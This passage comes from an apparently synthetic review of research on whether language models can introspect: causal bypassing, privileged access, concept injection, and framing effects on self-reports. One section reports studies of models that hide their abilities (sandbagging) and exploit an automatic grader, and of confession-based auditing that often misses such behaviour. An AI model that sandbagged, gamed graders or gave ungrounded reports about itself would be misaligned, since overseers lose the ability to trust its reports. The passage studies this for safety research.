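Whether the observer relies on access to its own network is less certain. It scored well above two larger outside models trained on the same questions, which scored 0.684 and 0.647, but this gap may overstate the advantage of self-access because those two models may have been poor judges. GLM-5.3 scored 0.828 just by reading the original conversations, with no such training. A fairer test would give the observer's training to an outside model that was already good at the task.

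## When a trained self-report is right for the wrong reason

Training can make a model's reports about itself accurate without making them depend on the states they describe. These reports stay accurate while conditions resemble those in training, but become wrong when the state changes and the report stays the same. Researchers can't use accuracy alone to tell them from reports that do depend on the state, so they also have to find out what causes a report.

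### Two paths from an intervention to a report

The usual test of grounding is to change a state and see whether the report changes too. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that an intervention can change the report in two ways. It can change the state, which then changes the report, or it can change the report directly, which they call causal bypassing.

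Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a cautious model to prefer risky gambles, and the model then describes itself as risk-seeking. That description may depend on the new preference. But the training may also have stored "I am risk-seeking" as a separate fact, much as a model stores the capital of France. The model would give the same answer in either case until someone removed the preference and left the stored fact in place.

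| Situation | Report that consults the preference | Report from a stored fact |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | "Cautious" | "Cautious" |
| After training | "Risk-seeking" | "Risk-seeking" |
| After removal of the preference alone | "Cautious" | "Risk-seeking" |

In the simplest case, where effects are proportional to their causes, an intervention I changes the state S and the report R by

S = cI

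R = aS + bI

The total change in the report is (ac + b)I. If c is 1, a fully grounded report (a = 1, b = 0) and a fully bypassed one (a = 0, b = 1) both change by I. To measure a alone, the researcher has to change S while holding I fixed.

Concept injection has this weakness when a model names the concept, because a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has recognized anything. Morris and Plunkett thought a model's report that it had been injected was safer evidence, since a vector for capital letters, for example, has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. They later added a note that this report might have the same problem. People who replied to their post argue that steering is blunt and poorly understood, so something other than introspection could make the model say "yes".

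One reply proposes a harder test, in which the researcher tells the model that some trials contain thoughts about one concept and then injects a different concept. A model that was making up its report would then tend to answer "no". Rivera and Africa's mismatch trials resemble this test, but they had trained their models on those trials.

A bypass can also arise because a state usually coincides with something easier to read. Rubin and colleagues summarize *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), by Zilu Tang and colleagues, as finding that accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on correlated information instead of the signal itself, and that training on interventions reduces this reliance.

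An invented example shows why such training could help. A model reads a sentence and has to say whether its activations are high or low along some direction. The topic of the sentence gives the right answer 90% of the time, while the model's own reading of the direction is right 85% of the time, so training on ordinary sentences favours answering from the topic. If the researcher pushes the activations up or down at random on half of the trials, the topic is right only half the time on those trials and 70% of the time overall. The model's own reading is still right 85% of the time, so training now favours the grounded report.

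### Beating an outside observer of equal cost

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) proposes a different test. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, the test requires a model's self-reports to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This advantage is called privileged access. The limit on computation matters because a third party with enough computing power could run a copy of the model and observe what it does, and no self-report could be more reliable than that.

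Suppose a model says, in a single run, whether its answer would change without a hint. An outsider could find out by running a copy with and without the hint, but this takes two runs, so it doesn't count as evidence against privileged access. A small classifier that reads only the question uses far less compute than one run. If the classifier predicts the change as well as the model does, the model has not demonstrated privileged access.

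This rule changes how to interpret several earlier results. Li and colleagues' labelling task does not demonstrate privileged access, because simple classifiers given only the input embeddings matched the model. Karvonen and colleagues' predictions don't either, since a Llama model of about the same size predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Guo and colleagues' model did outperform the rival they tested, a fresh copy they trained to explain it. Twenty models together predicted Claude 3 Haiku's errors better than Haiku did, but this may not be evidence against Haiku's privileged access, because asking 20 models probably takes more computation.

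Nobody can test every possible process, so a researcher can only show that a model beats the observers tried so far. If those observers are weak, an ordinary model can look introspective.

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Privileged access isn't sufficient because a model that classifies a review as positive uses its activations to do so, but nobody would call that introspection.

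They illustrate the gap with a rule that reports an alteration whenever the activations exceed a certain size. If an ordinary activation has length r and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length αr, the result has length

r · √(1 + α²)

At α = 4 this is about 4.1r, so an alarm set at 2r would detect almost every such injection. Its reports would be accurate and grounded, and an outsider who saw only the text could not match them. But the alarm would represent the model's state no more richly than a thermostat represents a room.

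### When a prompt passes for an injection

In Lindsey's experiment, the model was in an unusual state only on the trials with an injection, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would have scored as well as one that could detect injections. To separate these abilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unaltered but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

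When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could report only an injected thought or nothing unusual, they seemed to reproduce Lindsey's result. They detected a fair share of injections and gave very few false alarms on ordinary sham trials. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed them towards the concept.

Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. The larger Llama model performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three. Llama-3.1-8B did no better.

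The results with three options are stronger evidence than those with two. When a prompt pushes a model towards a concept and the only options are "injected thought" and "nothing", neither is fully correct, and "injected thought" may be closer to the truth. With three options, the correct answer was available and the manipulation was visible in the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two options doesn't establish introspection, but they don't claim that these models lack it. They expect that researchers could train models to distinguish injected concepts from prompted ones.

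### Noticing a disturbance and guessing its content

A model that correctly reports an injection may still be guessing when it names the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama on 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

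The wrong guesses are the most telling evidence. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, common and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partly recognized the concepts, an injection of "oceans" should sometimes have led to related guesses such as "rivers".

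Stopping the injection before Qwen began its reply barely changed how often Qwen detected it. But Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in the middle or later layers. This fits a causal bypass, because an injection that continues during the reply keeps pushing the model towards the concept's word. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 for injections at layer 35.

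In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the injected concept. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. The difference between these gains is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, because the model could copy the name from the conversation.

The headline detection rates probably overstate sensitivity to injections. Qwen had no false alarms in 30 sham trials and Llama had none in 50, but these results are compatible with true false-alarm rates of up to about 10% and 6%. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself, which suggests a bias toward "yes" specific to this kind of question. Even at one of the researchers' most trusted settings, injections led Qwen to report feeling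 as though it had hands 29% of the time and to agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rates were higher than these, so some sensitivity remains.

*Latent Introspection* provides contrary evidence, since Qwen-32B could often pick the injected concept from a list after the researchers had removed the vector. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a word more likely long after it ends, even if the model doesn't recognize that an injection occurred. The experiment shows that information about the concept persists, but not that the detection mechanism uses it.

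### Can detection alone count as introspection?

Lederman and Mahowald still call what they found introspection. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which someone notices that something has happened in their mind and then invents an explanation. People can also report a state correctly without knowing its source, as when someone truthfully says they feel dizzy but doesn't know whether a drug or a fairground ride caused it.

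Other defenders use a functional definition, which asks what a process does rather than what kind of representation it involves. Lindsey claims only a functional and unreliable form of introspective awareness. Zou and colleagues likewise argue that their models process information about an internal state and regulate whether it reaches the answer. Random directions of the same length failed in their tests, which also counts against the simplest version of the alarm because it means the models were not just measuring the size of the disturbance.

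Singh and colleagues would accept much of this. They say their target is the strong notion of introspection, not the functional definitions other researchers use. They also acknowledge that a genuine monitor could represent a state's content without representing its origin. A model that fails to distinguish prompts from injections could therefore still have some kind of self-monitoring.

The functional defence is convincing for reports of a disturbance, but it doesn't extend to a model's account of its reasons.

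In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of concept injection experiments, repeated existing tests on a wide range of models, and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. The most promising candidates for introspection are the leading companies' models, whose activations outsiders can't examine, so Shiller argues that researchers with access should have to show that these models are different. This seems fair, since Lindsey's best results came from models that nobody outside Anthropic can inject concepts into.

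### What a reward for accurate-looking reports can teach

If one answer is usually right, a model can earn a high reward by always giving it. Suppose a model has a certain internal state on 90% of training examples. Always reporting that state would be right 90% of the time, so training would favour it over reports that depend on the model's actual state but are right only 85% of the time. Including equal numbers of examples with and without the state would remove this incentive. The incentive returns if a grader rewards reports for sounding plausible, because the model can then score well by giving the answer the grader expects, whether or not it is true.

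Training a model to report on itself does not always teach it stock answers. Guo and colleagues trained a model that explained its changed behaviour better than its original behaviour, which it could not have done if it had only memorized its training answers. But they could measure the behaviour, and researchers usually have no way to do the same for claims about feelings or experiences.

Training a model on unchecked claims about its inner states can teach it to affirm or deny those states regardless of the facts. For example, the preference pairs that Macar and colleagues used to improve detection also rewarded unchecked claims about functional internal states. Training a model to deny all such states has the same flaw, because the denial doesn't depend on what is happening inside the model either.

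Both kinds of training reduce what an observer can learn from the report. The value of a report as evidence depends on a ratio:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the state is present) / P(report if it is absent)

Suppose a state is present 20% of the time, and an untrained model reports it in 60% of the cases where it is present and 10% of those where it is absent. A report is six times as likely when the state is present, so it raises the probability of the state from 20% to 60%. If training makes the model report the state 95% of the time whether or not it is present, the model reports more of the real cases, but a report is no longer evidence of the state and the probability stays at 20%.

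Optimizing a report doesn't always have this effect. Rivera and Africa's best model reported 95.5% of injections, and its true false-alarm rate was probably no higher than 2.4%, so the ratio of the first rate to the second is about 40 or more. Training made the model's report more informative because the training labels came from a known intervention. The figure applies only to injections like those in training, so it is no reason to believe the model's claims about other states.

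### Reports that follow the framing

A self-report can also depend on the wording of its context. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. With each action, the models rated how unpleasant their state was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

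In some runs, the models could use a tool described as relieving strain by resetting their internal state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete, and the task stayed impossible. After the models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points.

| Model | Uses of the tool | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64 | −0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | −1.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | −1.52 |
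| Grok 4 | 159 | −1.38 |

GPT-5.1 had less room to improve, because its average rating before using the tool was only 2.08, against at least 4 for the others.

The models chose when to use the tool, so their ratings might have fallen anyway if they tended to use it at the worst moments. Szeider compared the tool with a neutral one that reported the system's status. Using the neutral tool left Opus's average rating unchanged and lowered GPT-5.1's by only 0.08. This comparison helps, but it rests on little data for some models. Opus used the neutral tool only about ten times, or in 2% of its actions in those runs.

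In further runs, Szeider identified the tool's description as the main cause. When he kept the promise of relief in the description but made the tool's reply neutral, ratings fell by 1.29 points, about as much as before. Telling the models to ignore the tool's language and rate only progress on the task did not suppress the effect in two of the four.

The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how the task was going. It is less certain that they were also false reports of an internal state, because reading about relief might change something inside a model, which the rating could then describe correctly. Szeider acknowledges this possibility, and testing it would require access to the activations.

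In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad did change the activations. Konrad asked three open models to report on emotion-like states under a named intervention, and varied the worked examples in the prompt. When the examples came from a different intervention, the reports moved towards that intervention's answers. Stating explicitly which intervention the question concerned reduced the effect. A test that always used matching examples would have overstated how far the reports depended on the activations.

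### Training models to report misconduct

Self-reports would be especially useful if models could report their own misconduct. Rewarding confessions directly is risky because a model could misbehave to have something to confess, just as rewarding a model only for self-knowledge can lead it to make errors deliberately. The introspection adapters described earlier avoid this problem because researchers set each model's behaviours before training the adapter to report them. Anthropic found that the adapters were more accurate and worked in more new cases with larger models and more diverse training data.

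Even with an adapter's help, the agent that investigated the AuditBench models still failed 41% of the time, and the model that exploited an automatic grader left out 69% of its known behaviours.

False confessions limit the method too. Models that hid their abilities confessed to it only about twice as often as models that hid nothing (33% against 16% of reports), so neither a confession nor its absence would justify much confidence. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding abilities, a confession raises this to about 19%, and a report without one lowers it only to about 8%.

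The reports may also depend on something other than the behaviour they describe. The adapter described a behaviour more than twice as often when researchers had added it to a model as when the original model already had it. The adapter may be responding to traces of recent fine-tuning more than to the behaviour itself, or it may have learned to ignore anything that all its training models had in common. Either way, its success with planted misconduct probably overstates how well it would reveal misconduct that arose during a model's original training.

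### Checks for grounded reports

The simplest check is to test reports on interventions not used in training. For injections, these could include vectors computed differently and added at other layers. For preferences, they could include new choices whose correct description is the opposite of the usual one. A model that relies on stock answers, or on a shortcut specific to its training data, should do much worse on these tests. However, poor performance doesn't prove that the model's original reports were ungrounded. Rivera and Africa's models failed on unfamiliar vectors, but they may still have read the familiar ones correctly.

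A second check is to change the model's internal state while keeping the prompt the same. A report that depends only on the context will not change. Researchers should also do the reverse, as Konrad did, and change the framing or the examples while keeping the intervention fixed. Reports that change with the framing or examples but not with the internal state depend on the context.

Researchers can remove a preference that training put into the weights, then ask the model about it again. If the model still describes the preference after it has stopped affecting its choices, the model is relying on a stored description. This test requires removing the preference while leaving the description intact, which is difficult when both came from the same fine-tuning. Attribution similarity, which Atkinson and colleagues used to compare the parts of an adapter behind choices and reports, can help show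 whether the preference and the description are separate.

A third check is to give an outside observer the same text, the same training examples and no more computing power than the model uses for its report. The observer should already be good at the task before this training, so that the model doesn't win only because the observer is weak. Both should judge the same cases. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the model alone is right on 100 and the observer alone is right on 50. The model is then more accurate by 5 percentage points, give or take about 2.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

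A model that detects only unusually large activations could pass all three checks. It would respond to new injections and to internal changes made while the prompt stayed the same, and an observer who saw only the text could not match its accuracy. To rule this out, researchers need to include trials in which ordinary text produces an equally unusual state, and to ask the model what the state contains. If its answers are no more accurate than a default guess such as "apple", the model has detected a disturbance but cannot describe it.
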